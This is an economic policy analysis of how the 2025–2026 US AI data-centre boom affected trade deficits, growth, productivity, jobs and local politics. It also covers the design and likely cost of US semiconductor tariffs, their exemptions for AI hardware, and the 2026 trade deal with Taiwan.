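Waugh calls this a "simple accounting exercise", and it has several weaknesses. His benchmark is the growth of other imports, which tariffs held down in 2025. AI-related imports faced lower tariffs, so they might have grown faster even without a boom. Lower tariffs can't fully explain the gap, because the two groups moved together until the end of 2023 and separated in early 2024, a year before the new tariffs.

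Some of the products also have other uses. Imports of refined copper rose 150%, but traders were rushing copper into the country in 2025 because they feared a tariff. Waugh measures imports in dollars, so higher prices may account for part of the increase. Fiori and colleagues report that import prices for computers and semiconductors have started rising after decades of decline. To the extent that prices explain the increase, the United States got less compute for its money than the 73% suggests.

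The exercise's biggest weakness is that it assumes nothing else would have changed. If companies had bought fewer servers, interest rates would probably have been lower, and other firms might have built more factories and offices, partly with imported materials. But share prices would also have been lower, so households would have felt poorer and bought fewer imports.

Jason Furman of the Peterson Institute for International Economics tried to account for such reactions. In November 2026 he simulated the economy with and without the AI boom in FRB/US, a model the Federal Reserve uses. Chinn (2026), in *Furman and FRB/US on the AI Boom’s Impact*, recommends the result to readers who want a "more general equilibrium view", in which markets adjust to each other.

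FRB/US is a large set of equations, mostly estimated from past data, for household spending, business investment, prices, interest rates and trade. Removing investment from the model slows the simulated economy. If the simulated Federal Reserve follows its usual rule, it then cuts interest rates, which revives some other spending and weakens the dollar. Osmonbekov reports Furman's finding that without the boom the 2026 trade deficit could have fallen to "the lowest share of GDP since 1998".

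The results of a simulation like this depend on assumptions about how the Federal Reserve would have responded and how much of the missing investment would have been imported. The import assumption is especially important for AI because companies import about 90% of their high-tech equipment, a much larger share than for most other investment. A model that assumed an average import share for servers would therefore understate the effect on trade.

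The New York Fed study by Di Giovanni seems to contradict both Waugh and Furman, since it attributes essentially none of the wider deficit to investment. But the three answer different questions:

| | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Waugh | 2025 with AI-related trade growing as slowly as other trade | The goods deficit would have been 16% smaller |
| Furman | A simulated 2026 without the AI boom | The trade deficit could have been the smallest since 1998, as a share of GDP |
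| Di Giovanni | The years before the pandemic | Higher investment explains essentially none of the wider deficit |

Waugh's and Furman's comparisons are more useful for judging a policy. But Di Giovanni warns, according to EconoTimes, that AI could start to widen the deficit by his measure too if technology companies carry out their spending plans for 2026 and 2027 while housing and other investment recover.

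### Record imports and a smaller deficit

In October 2026, goods imports reached $365.3 billion and the goods deficit rose by $14.4 billion from the previous month to $149.5 billion, which looked bad by the administration's own standard. But the total deficit, which includes services, was 12.2% smaller in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025.

Both can be true because the deficit was very large in early 2025. Companies rushed to import goods before expected tariffs took effect, according to AFP's *US Trade Deficit Contracts Slightly in September* (2026), then bought less while they used up their stocks. The table shows the average monthly deficit in goods and services. The third-quarter figures come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Trade Deficit Narrows in September as Imports Set Records* (2026) and BEA's *International Trade in Goods and Services* (2025). The first-half figures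 are rough, calculated by subtracting the third-quarter figures from the nine-month totals.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January–June | $94 billion | $60 billion |
| July–September | $63 billion | $101 billion |

Compared with a year earlier, the deficit was about $206 billion smaller in the first half of 2026 but about $113 billion larger in the third quarter. Over the full nine months, it was $92.4 billion smaller.

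The goods deficit was about $90 billion larger in October 2026 than in October 2025, when it was $59.1 billion. That one month probably erased most of the nine months' improvement, and all of it may already be gone.

AI didn't cause all of that $90 billion. The trade balance was unusually good in October 2025, partly because exports of gold and other precious metals jumped by more than $10 billion. Imports of capital goods are a better indicator of the boom. They were 77.2% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, according to *Goods trade deficit widens as AI-related demand pushes imports to record high*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

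The tariffs could appear to be working if changes in imports are measured from January 2025, but to have failed if they are measured from September 2025. Neither comparison reveals much about the tariffs' effect, because the rush to import shifted purchases from one month to another and the AI boom would have raised imports under almost any tariff that exempted servers.

### Growth and productivity

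The trade figures led some economists to expect a poor third quarter. Pantheon Macroeconomics, a forecasting firm, estimated trade had subtracted four percentage points from growth and thought growth of around 1% was likely. The government's revised estimate was an annual rate of 4.3% (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

But imported servers raise measured investment as much as they raise imports, so a large "drag from trade" doesn't mean the servers made the economy smaller. The forecasters knew this, but the monthly import figures come out before most of the investment figures, which makes it easy to underestimate the offsetting investment.

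The same accounting limits how much of the 4.3% can be attributed to AI. If a company spends $100 billion on equipment and imports 90% of it, only about $10 billion adds directly to American output. The domestic contribution comes largely from construction, electrical work and software. *Will Artificial Intelligence Do More Harm Than Good*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how AI has also contributed indirectly by raising share prices, which leads shareholders to spend more. Axios' report attributes the upward revision to both AI-driven business investment and consumer spending.

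Some of the growth would have happened without the AI boom. Lael Brainard, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, thinks AI companies' demand for capital raises borrowing costs for everyone else. She argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Structural Shifts, and Monetary Policy* (2025) that this crowds out investment in other industries, especially capital-intensive ones. This is consistent with Di Giovanni's finding that total investment has hardly risen. But weak housing and factory construction also have other causes, so AI can't account for the whole shortfall.

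In *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy*, Josh Bivens, chief economist of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to organised labour, asks whether AI spending is the only thing keeping the United States out of a recession and answers "Not really". He thinks unemployment would probably have been somewhat higher without it. That seems about right, since the boom supports an economy that looks weak elsewhere, but consumers were also spending heavily.

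Productivity is a better test of whether AI is benefiting the economy yet. Output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). That is a respectable rate, but at the low end of the range for the past two years. Productivity growth hasn't sped up as AI investment has grown.

Output per hour can also rise for reasons other than better technology. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a San Francisco Fed estimate of *total factor productivity*, whose growth is the output growth that remains after subtracting the effects of more labour and capital. The estimate also removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. Total factor productivity measured this way rose by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour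 rose about 2.5%.

This is good evidence against crediting AI with a productivity boom in 2025, but weak evidence about the future. Estimates for a single year are noisy, and Fiori and colleagues find that total factor productivity eventually rises by about half a percentage point after a typical investment-specific shock, as companies install the new equipment and learn to use it. Ding would expect the gains to take even longer.

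### Pay, prices and jobs

Fast growth did little to raise workers' share of the economy. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in the third quarter, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total that people, companies and governments earn from producing GDP. The year 2026 is on track to be the first full year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

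AI could be reducing labour's share of income in two ways. It raises profits at the companies that sell chips and cloud services, and it raises depreciation, which statisticians count as part of gross income. Chips become obsolete within years, so a country with many data centres has to set aside more of its income to replace its chips.

Higher tariff revenue also reduces labour's share of gross domestic income, which includes taxes on imports, even if profits stay the same. The share had also been declining gradually for decades before the AI boom. It reached a record low during the boom, but nobody can yet say how much of that the boom caused.

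Liberty Street Economics (2026) estimates that each percentage point added to the average tariff raises consumer goods prices by about a quarter of a percent after a year. Shoppers therefore bear much of the cost of the tariffs, which data centre builders largely avoid through exemptions for AI hardware. Ending the exemptions would help shoppers only if the government used the revenue to cut other taxes or tariffs.

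Data centre builders also compete with other buyers for cooling systems. Axios points out that the same systems go into apartment buildings and offices, and higher demand raises the price for everyone.

Hiring has been weak. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, 2026) also gives an unemployment rate of 4.0%, which is low. These figures are hard to reconcile if AI is putting many people out of work, but they make sense if few new workers are looking for jobs. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, made this point about 2025 in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), noting that job creation and labour force growth were both near zero. An economy whose labour force isn't growing needs hardly any new jobs to keep unemployment steady.

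Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers usually lay off well over a million people a month. Companies have some reason to exaggerate AI's role, since adopting AI sounds better than having hired too many people. But the count also leaves out people whom companies didn't hire because AI could do the job.

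Goldman estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Subtracting the layoffs from this figure would not give the net change in jobs, because the layoffs are a total over three and a half years and many of those people will have found other work. The construction jobs exist now and will last only as long as companies keep building. They also go to different people, since a marketing writer who loses a job in Chicago is unlikely to become an electrician in rural Texas.

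So far the clearest winners are shareholders in AI companies, people who build data centres, and suppliers in Taiwan and Mexico. Consumers may gain a lot from AI itself, but GDP excludes much of that gain. Someone who uses a free chatbot to sort out a tax problem instead of paying an accountant is better off, but measured output may fall.

### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, local voters in 10 states considered 41 measures to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, Capital B reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

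The result doesn't measure national opinion of AI, because measures like these get onto the ballot where people have already organised against a project, and people who like AI may still not want to live beside a data centre. Electricity bills also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as more expensive fuel and repairs to old power lines.

The votes show how unevenly the benefits and burdens of data centres are distributed. A data centre can serve customers anywhere, and its profits go to shareholders who mostly live elsewhere. It employs many people during construction but few afterwards. A town that agrees to host one therefore accepts noise and a strained grid in return for tax revenue, which is lower if the state has offered the company a tax break.

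Local opposition to data centres is a practical problem for an AI-first policy. The president can exempt chips from tariffs, but companies also need land, electricity and permission to build, and local voters have a say in all three. If voters keep refusing, companies may build abroad, and American firms would then own compute on land that another government controls. One remedy is to pay host communities more, for example by making data centres cover the full cost of new power lines. That would make compute more expensive, but probably by less than losing the sites would.

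### Relying on one kind of investment

The IMF (2026) describes US growth as a "two-speed expansion" in which AI-intensive sectors are growing faster than the rest, which leaves the economy vulnerable if those sectors stop growing. According to Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), in the third quarter of 2025 the largest technology companies for the first time spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations. They must cover the difference by borrowing, selling shares or spending their reserves, so the boom depends partly on investors staying optimistic.

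Bivens thinks AI spending could reverse quickly, and that the government should then respond as it would to any recession, by supporting demand. He doesn't expect an AI-driven financial crisis, "at least not yet". Di Giovanni's comparison with the dot-com boom offers some support for this view. Between 1995 and 2000, private saving fell by nearly three percentage points of GDP as households spent their stock market gains. Since 2023, it has averaged only half a point less than before the pandemic. Business saving was about 10.9% of GDP over the latest four quarters he studied, compared with a low of about 8.8% around the end of 2000. American households and companies therefore had more of a cushion in early 2026 than when the dot-com boom ended.

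The import figures also suggest that a bust would be less dangerous for the United States than the headline spending implies. If companies cut equipment orders by $100 billion and 90% of the equipment is imported, foreign suppliers lose about $90 billion of sales and American producers lose about $10 billion, plus any construction spending the companies also cut. Fiori and colleagues find that US investment booms raise output in Taiwan and South Korea by more than their overall trade with America would suggest, so these two allies would probably suffer in a bust. Falling share prices would do more damage at home than the lost orders, because households would spend less. The trade deficit would probably shrink, as it did in the recession of 2008–2009.

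The boom could also stall if hardware stops arriving. In a May 2026 post, Liberty Street Economics warned that data centre builders depend on suppliers in southeast Asia, many of them in countries that rely on energy from the Middle East. Demand and supply are both concentrated, and a tariff exemption would not prevent a power shortage in a country such as Vietnam from disrupting hardware shipments.

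The best reply to these worries is that the imports are productive capital. A country that borrows from abroad to buy servers can repay the loan from what the servers earn, which it couldn't do if it had bought televisions. On this view, the 2026 deficit is much healthier than a deficit of the same size caused by consumption, and policymakers who try to shrink it by discouraging investment are making the country poorer.

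The reply is correct about how to judge a deficit, but it depends on the servers earning enough. Suppose a company buys $100 billion of equipment and investors require an 8% return. If the equipment lasts 20 years, it has to bring in about $10 billion a year after running costs. If it lasts five years, as AI chips might, it has to bring in about $25 billion. Railways lasted long enough for demand to grow, but if a data centre's customers take five years to arrive, its chips will be old by then.

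The boom could benefit the country even if shareholders lose money, because users may get far more value from AI than they pay for it. Someone who accepts the premises of the AI-first argument could add that compute, like an aircraft carrier, is worth having for its strategic value. But the government is then relying on private investors to fund a strategic asset, and they will stop when they expect to lose money.

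The servers' earnings may eventually improve the trade balance, too. When a foreign company pays for an American AI model, the payment counts as an export of services, so it doesn't appear in the goods deficit that Waugh and the October headlines refer to, although the hardware used to run the model does. In World Trade Organization simulations quoted in Conversable Economist's *How AI Boosts International Trade* (2026), AI raises world trade in digitally deliverable services such as these by 42% by 2040, and all trade by 34 to 37%.

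Those projections are for the whole world and don't show how much of the trade will be American. Fiori and colleagues expect service exports to offset the hardware imports only slowly. Waugh told Axios that the conflict between AI and the trade balance might disappear in the long run if American factories start making more of the hardware. Exempting imported hardware from tariffs gives companies little reason to build those factories.

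## US semiconductor tariffs and the exemption for data centres

The Trump administration wants companies to build data centres quickly, which for now means importing most of the hardware. It also wants companies to make more chips in the United States, and its preferred way to encourage this is a tariff that makes foreign chips more expensive. These goals conflict, so since April 2025 it has threatened broad tariffs on chips while exempting most of the ones that AI companies buy.

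Trump left semiconductors out of the "reciprocal" tariffs he announced on 2 April 2025, and nine days later he exempted servers, laptops and smartphones as well. But that month the Commerce Department also opened a Section 232 investigation that could lead to tariffs on chips, the machines that make them and the products that contain them.

The exemptions from the reciprocal tariffs stopped mattering in 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency law behind those tariffs doesn't allow tariffs. The government maintains in the Federal Register's *Implementing Certain Tariff-Related Elements of a Trade and Security Agreement* (2026) that the ruling doesn't affect Section 232, a separate law, so the threat of tariffs on chips remains.

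### The January 2026 tariff

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick finished the investigation in December 2025. According to the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), he found that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10% of those it needs. He also found that imports of AI chips threaten national security only "when such importation does not contribute to the buildout" of the American technology supply chain. A chip imported for an American data centre is therefore not considered a threat, even if the same Taiwanese factory makes other chips that are.

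Trump adopted a two-phase plan. Phase one, which began on 15 January 2026, puts a 25% tariff on a narrow set of advanced chips and on machines that contain them. Phase two would be a broader tariff at a "significant" rate, with relief for companies that invest in American chip production.

The January tariff covers only chips inside one of two technical ranges. The government gives each chip a score for *total processing performance*, which is roughly the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. It also looks at memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can exchange with its memory each second. A chip has to meet both limits of the same range:

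| | Processing score | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|
| First taxed range | 14,000–17,500 | 4,500–5,000 |
| Second taxed range | 20,800–21,100 | 5,800–6,200 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 |

The H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 is about 15,800, so it falls in the first range. The newer and faster B200 falls outside both.

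An H200 chip is exempt from the tariff if it is imported for one of seven uses in the United States: data centres, repairs, research, startups, consumer electronics, civil industry or the public sector. The data-centre exemption covers only sites that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. The law firm White & Case explains in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* that the tariff applies to chips not intended for use in the United States, which is how the government collects a share of Nvidia's sales to China.

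Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, credits the data-centre exemption with letting in $143.2 billion of computer processing units almost untaxed in the first half of 2026. The technical ranges that determine which chips are taxed probably mattered more. Most new AI data centres use chips more recent than the H200, and a server full of B200s would incur no tariff even without the exemption. Ending the exemption would therefore cost builders little unless the government also taxed more kinds of chips. A 25% tariff on the whole $143.2 billion would have cost companies about $36 billion in six months if they had bought the same amount.

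### The second phase

Lutnick had until 1 July 2026 to update Trump on the market for data-centre chips, so that Trump could decide whether to change the tariff. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) says the government still hadn't published a report in late August.

By then officials were working on phase two. *美, 반도체·서버·노트북에 추가 관세 검토* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of American press reports, describes a plan to impose tariffs on chips, servers and laptops in stages and to exempt foreign companies according to how much they invest in American chip production. Officials hadn't settled the rates. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* added that they might scrap the data-centre exemption. On 2 September Lutnick said that companies producing in the United States would pay no tariff and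 that others should expect one (*Lutnick*, The Korea Times, 2026).

The exemption was still under review on 23 October, according to *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) by the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta. The administration appears not to have issued phase two by early December.

The delay discourages investment in both data centres and American chip factories. A company planning a data centre for 2028 doesn't know what its servers will cost, and a chipmaker deciding whether to build an American factory doesn't know whether its biggest customers will ever have to pay the tariff that is supposed to make the factory worthwhile.

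### The Section 301 proposals

In March 2026 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened Section 301 investigations into 16 economies for "structural excess capacity", meaning their factories can make more than buyers want. One sign it looked for was a large or persistent trade surplus (Federal Register, 2026). Almazora (2026), in *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*, describes the result as an attempt to rebuild a tariff programme that federal courts had cut down twice that year.

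On 25 November USTR (2026) announced findings against 14 of the 16. The proposed maximum rates come from Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026):

| Economy | Proposed maximum | With a new trade agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 35% | 20% |
| India | 25% | 17% |
| Singapore | 20% | 10% |
| China | 20% on most goods, less or nothing on listed ones | no lower rate proposed |
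| Bangladesh, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand | 18% | no lower rate proposed |
| EU, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan | 15% | existing deals already reflected |

Stevenson's *List of Countries Hit By New Trump Tariffs* says China's rate would come on top of duties of roughly 25% from Trump's first term. None of the proposed tariffs was in effect on 3 December. The hearings start on 25 January 2027, so USTR can hardly impose the tariffs before February.

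Most AI hardware would escape. 羅 (2026), in *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免*, a Taiwanese news report, goes through the notice for Taiwan and its list of exclusions:

| Exempt for any use | Exempt only for civil aircraft |
|---|---|
| Servers, laptops, processing and storage units | Power supplies |
| Circuit boards and other computer parts | Batteries |
| Switches and routers | Fans |
| Processors and memory chips | Heat exchangers |

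The notice for South Korea, which makes much of the memory in AI servers, also leaves out semiconductors and computer equipment, as 안 (2026) reports in *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*.

These exclusions protect the data centre build-out, but they work against American manufacturing. Suppose a rack of servers costs $3 million, including $200,000 of Taiwanese power supplies, fans and heat exchangers. If a company assembles the rack in Taiwan, it enters the United States free of the new tariff. If the company imports the parts and assembles the rack in Texas, it pays 15% on the $200,000, or $30,000. A tariff on inputs but not on the finished product puts the domestic producer at a disadvantage, which economists call *negative effective protection*. The $30,000 is only 1% of the cost of the rack, but server assembly has thin margins.

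The exclusions would also exempt most of the products that gave USTR its reason for the tariff. Taiwan has a large trade surplus with the United States partly because American companies buy so many of its servers, and 羅 notes that USTR considers the effect of Taiwan's industrial policy especially clear in electronics, semiconductors and communications. The tariff would still apply to other Taiwanese goods, such as bicycles and hand tools, even though AI companies helped to create the surplus. The trade analyst Gundermann (2026) argues in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* that the tariffs will hurt American efforts to reduce excess capacity around the world.

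CCIA makes a fair point that if the tariffs are meant to deal with a surplus of manufactured goods, it makes no sense to drop the exclusions for AI hardware, which is in short supply.

Mexico is one of the two economies for which USTR has made no finding. It supplies so much AI hardware that a later finding on Mexico could affect data centre builders more than most of the 14 findings already made.

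### What a wider tariff would cost

The tariffs' cost to builders depends on how much of their spending on a data centre goes to imported chips. CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* puts chips at about 54% of spending. Servers account for 52% of spending, and chips make up as much as 87% of a server's value, so servers' chips alone are up to 45% of spending. Storage equipment accounts for another 12%, and chips make up about four-fifths of its value, which adds roughly 9%.

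A 25% tariff would therefore raise the cost of a data centre by 13.5% (0.25 × 0.54) if it applied to every chip. But it applies only to imports, and CSIS estimates that the United States imports 60% of the chips it uses. On that estimate, the increase is 8.1% (0.25 × 0.54 × 0.60).

CSIS expects Americans to spend $2.7 trillion on data centres by 2030 and warns that a 100% tariff on all chips and products containing them would add $1.4 trillion to that cost. CSIS seems to have applied the tariff to every chip in this estimate, because 54% of $2.7 trillion is about $1.46 trillion. In the same brief, however, CSIS says importers would pay the tariff on only 60% of the chips, which would make the extra cost about $870 billion.

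The 60% import share may be too low for data centres, because it is an average for all chips, including the simple ones in cars and washing machines, and the United States makes few of the processors used in AI servers. If 90% of data-centre chips came from abroad, a 25% tariff would add about 12%.

CSIS considers several ways to design the tariff. The table applies a 25% rate to its assumptions about chips and its $2.7 trillion total, with the trade group's estimate added for comparison:

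| Who pays a 25% tariff | Increase in cost | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| All chips, including American ones | 13.5% | $365 billion |
| Imported chips | 8.1% | $219 billion |
| Only imported chips that arrive inside other products | 6.5% | $175 billion |
| Imported chips, except Taiwan's | 2.1% | $58 billion |
| Chips and whole servers (CCIA) | 15.6% | $421 billion |

Exempting chips imported on their own helps little because about 80% of imported chips arrive inside other products. Exempting Taiwan helps a great deal, leaving 15.8% of data-centre chips subject to the tariff by CSIS's estimate, which uses Taiwan's 44.2% share of American logic chips as a guide. In calculating the cost of a 100% tariff, however, CSIS mistakenly raises chip prices by 31.6%, double the correct figure of 15.8%.

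CSIS also considers a version of the tariff that exempts every company that manufactures or has promised to manufacture in the United States. It expects this version to add very little, because the exemption would cover most of the large chipmakers and their customers.

CCIA's estimate of 15.6% is higher than CSIS's 13.5% mainly because CCIA applies the tariff to whole servers, including their metal, fans and circuit boards. A 25% tariff adds 15.6% to total spending if it applies to 62.4% of that spending, which is close to the 65.5% that CSIS attributes to servers, storage and networking combined. The two estimates are not independent, because CCIA paid for the CSIS brief, and CCIA's members would pay the tariff. CSIS's two errors both exaggerate the cost, but its assumptions are clear enough for anyone to redo the calculations, and its last scenario weakens the case for alarm.

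CCIA's estimates of the economic damage deserve more suspicion. In June 2026 it estimated that a 25% tariff on chips for data centres would cost $90 billion a year and put 243,000 jobs at risk. By October it had raised this to $180 billion a year and 474,000 jobs, after including more investment and updating its economic data. It puts the $180 billion at 0.56% of GDP.

CCIA considers $900 billion of data centre investment at risk between 2027 and 2031, an average of $180 billion a year. Much of that money would pay for imported equipment, and losing that part wouldn't reduce GDP. If imports made up half of the lost spending, the direct loss of American output would be about $90 billion a year. Some of the money not spent on data centres would also go into other American investments, which would offset part of the loss.

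CCIA also argues that servers from Mexico are becoming more expensive rather than more numerous. The number of processing units imported from Mexico fell by 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times. CCIA warns that taxing such goods could set off a price spiral. However, a 2025 server with AI processors does far more than an ordinary 2019 server, so the higher value reflects a better machine as well as a higher price.

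ITIF asks a broader question. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* models the effect on growth of a permanent tariff on all imported chips, in four steps:

1. A 25% tariff raises the price of computing and communications equipment by 22.6%, since imported chips already face an average tariff of 2.4%.
2. Buyers cut their purchases by 1.15% for every 1% increase in price. Applied to the $48.1 billion of chips imported in 2025, this is a reduction of $12.5 billion.
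3. The country's stock of such equipment, which ITIF puts at $396 billion, shrinks by 3.2%.
4. Each 1% lost from the stock reduces GDP by 0.06%, so growth falls by 0.19 percentage points in the first year.

| Tariff | Growth lost in year 1 | Growth lost in year 10 | Cumulative loss per person by year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 points | 0.17 points | $1,454 |
| 25% | 0.19 points | 0.60 points | $4,825 |
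| 50% | 0.40 points | 1.94 points | $12,825 |

The first-year loss at 25% is $170 per person, or about $58 billion nationally. This implies that each dollar of equipment companies don't buy would reduce output by more than four dollars within a year, which is hard to believe. One reason the figure is so high is that ITIF derives its $396 billion from manufacturers' equipment alone, while the 0.06% in step 4 is for equipment across the whole economy. With a larger stock, the same cut in purchases would do less harm. ITIF also assumes the price of finished equipment rises by as much as the price of chips, although chips are only part of the cost.

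The model also leaves chips that arrive inside servers out of its $48.1 billion figure, which makes its estimate too low. Hsiao counts almost three times that amount in processing units in half a year. So the model is useful for showing how a tax on equipment slows growth over time, but its numbers provide little information about data centres.

All these calculations assume that buyers pay the whole tariff. When chips are scarce, their price depends on what buyers will pay, and sellers with large profit margins may have to absorb part of the tariff. The seller would often be Nvidia, an American company, which could also send more of its chips to countries without the tariff. American companies might then build more of their data centres abroad.

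Metal tariffs already add to the cost of data centres. The United States raised its tariffs on steel, aluminium and many copper products to 50% in 2025, then excluded AI processor boards and server racks from them in April 2026. According to CSIS, the tariffs mainly affect structural steel and cooling units, and even cooling systems made in America contain 30–60% imported parts.

### The case for taxing AI chips

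A defender of the tariff can argue that AI leadership depends on domestic chipmaking, although the estimates treat the two as competing goals. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the most advanced AI processors, most of them in Taiwan, which China claims and threatens to take by force. A blockade or an invasion could stop deliveries within days. American data centres would keep running, but their operators could not expand them much or replace chips that wear out or become obsolete. China would still be able to make less advanced chips on its own territory. China therefore has some power to end an American lead in compute that depends on Taiwan.

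Companies won't solve this problem by themselves. A company that pays extra for American-made chips bears the whole cost, while the added security benefits everyone, including competitors that keep buying cheaper chips. Economists have long accepted this gap between private and public benefit as a reason for governments to act.

Exempting data centres also spares the customers who could do most to move production to the United States. Data-centre chips make up almost 90% of Nvidia's sales, according to CSIS. If their buyers pay no tariff wherever the chips are made, the tariff encourages companies to build factories for car and laptop chips instead. The AI boom may also be the best time to move production, because AI companies are spending enough to support new factories and that demand may not return after a bust.

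Whether this justifies the cost depends on numbers nobody knows. Suppose losing Taiwan's chips would cost the United States $3 trillion and has a 10% chance of happening in the next decade, for an expected loss of $300 billion. If the tariff brings enough factories home to reduce the damage by a third, it is worth $100 billion. That is less than the $219 billion that a 25% tariff on imported chips would add to builders' bills, but much of that $219 billion is revenue the government can spend or return to taxpayers. If the true loss to the country is a quarter of it, about $55 billion, the tariff is worth having, unless the factories would have come anyway or arrive after the crisis.

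CSIS mainly objects to the tariff's timing. If American factories can't supply the chips until the end of the decade, a tariff before then raises the price of data centres without replacing many imports. CSIS therefore recommends exempting data-centre chips for five years and phasing the tariff in as American capacity reaches set milestones. A chipmaker that believed this schedule would have to start building soon, but it has reason to doubt it because AI companies will lobby for an extension and the government has already let the review of the current exemption drag on.

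The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) would scrap the chip tariffs and rely on a tax credit that covers 35% of the cost of investing in American chip factories. Companies can claim the credit only if they start construction by the end of 2026, and ITIF wants to extend that deadline to 2030. A credit fits an AI-first policy better than a tariff does because it makes American factories cheaper to build without making chips more expensive for data centres. But taxpayers pay for the credit, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone will buy the chips the new factories make.

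### The deal with Taiwan

The administration has also tried trading tariff relief for factories. On 15 January 2026, the day the chip tariff took effect, the offices that serve as unofficial embassies for the United States and Taiwan signed an agreement on trade and investment. The U.S. Commerce Department's *Fact Sheet* gives its main terms:

- The United States would cap its reciprocal tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%.
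- Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production.
- Taiwan would provide credit guarantees of at least $250 billion to support additional investment.
- Taiwanese companies that build chip factories in the United States could import a quota of chips free of Section 232 tariffs.

The two sums can't be counted together as $500 billion of investment, because a credit guarantee is a promise to repay a lender if the borrower can't. It may lead to a lot of investment or very little. The fact sheet gives the credit figure as "at least" $250 billion, but the later Federal Register notice on the agreement describes credit lines of "up to" that amount.

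The quotas let a company that is building an American factory import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying the tariff. Once the factory is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. If the factory will make 100 chips a month, the company can import 250 a month from Taiwan during construction. Afterwards it can import 150 and make 100 in America, so its tariff-free supply to American customers stays the same while 40% of the production moves to the US.

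The quotas could also strongly encourage American production at a low average cost. With a 25% tariff on a $1,000 chip, making one more chip in America avoids $250 of tariff on that chip and another $375 on the 1.5 chips it allows to be imported tariff-free. The saving is smaller if imports above the quota are charged a reduced rate, as the deal provides. Data centre builders would pay little extra as long as their suppliers stayed within the quota.

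For now the quotas have almost no benefit, because the government hasn't introduced the broad chip tariff they would provide relief from. If it does and keeps the data-centre exemption, AI chips still won't need a quota, so TSMC will gain nothing from one on its most valuable products. The exemption and the quotas are alternative ways of protecting data centres from the tariff, but only the quotas require a chipmaker to build a factory.

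The quotas would also be difficult to run. For example, TSMC might make a chip that Nvidia sells, another company puts in a server in Mexico, and a cloud company imports as part of that server. Officials would have to decide whose quota covers the chip. In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan still hadn't settled the final chip tariff rates or quotas, according to Focus Taiwan. USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* confirms only that Taiwan will get preferential treatment.

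The rest of the deal has also moved slowly. The two sides signed a fuller trade agreement on 12 February, but it wasn't in force in May, when the government carried out parts of the January deal, mostly lower tariffs on car parts and wood. The Supreme Court's ruling removed the reciprocal tariff that the 15% cap was meant to limit. In July USTR imposed a 10% Section 301 duty on some Taiwanese goods, and Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said the final rate would depend on the excess-capacity investigation (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026)). The 15% rate that USTR proposed in November would return Taiwan to roughly the rate it negotiated.

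### Building chip factories in the United States

A chip factory, or *fab*, costs more in the United States and takes longer to open. According to CSIS, a standard American fab for older types of logic chip costs 10% more to build and 35% more to run than an equivalent one in Taiwan, even after American subsidies. This is largely because labour costs in the United States are two to four times as high as in Asia. An American fab takes over three years on average to go from applying for permits to producing its first chips, about a year and a half longer than a Taiwanese one.

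Chipmakers may struggle most to find workers. CSIS cites a projection that the American chip industry will need nearly 115,000 more employees by 2030 and may fail to fill about 67,000 of the jobs. Building several fabs at once would make the shortage worse, and a company can't train an experienced process engineer in a few months.

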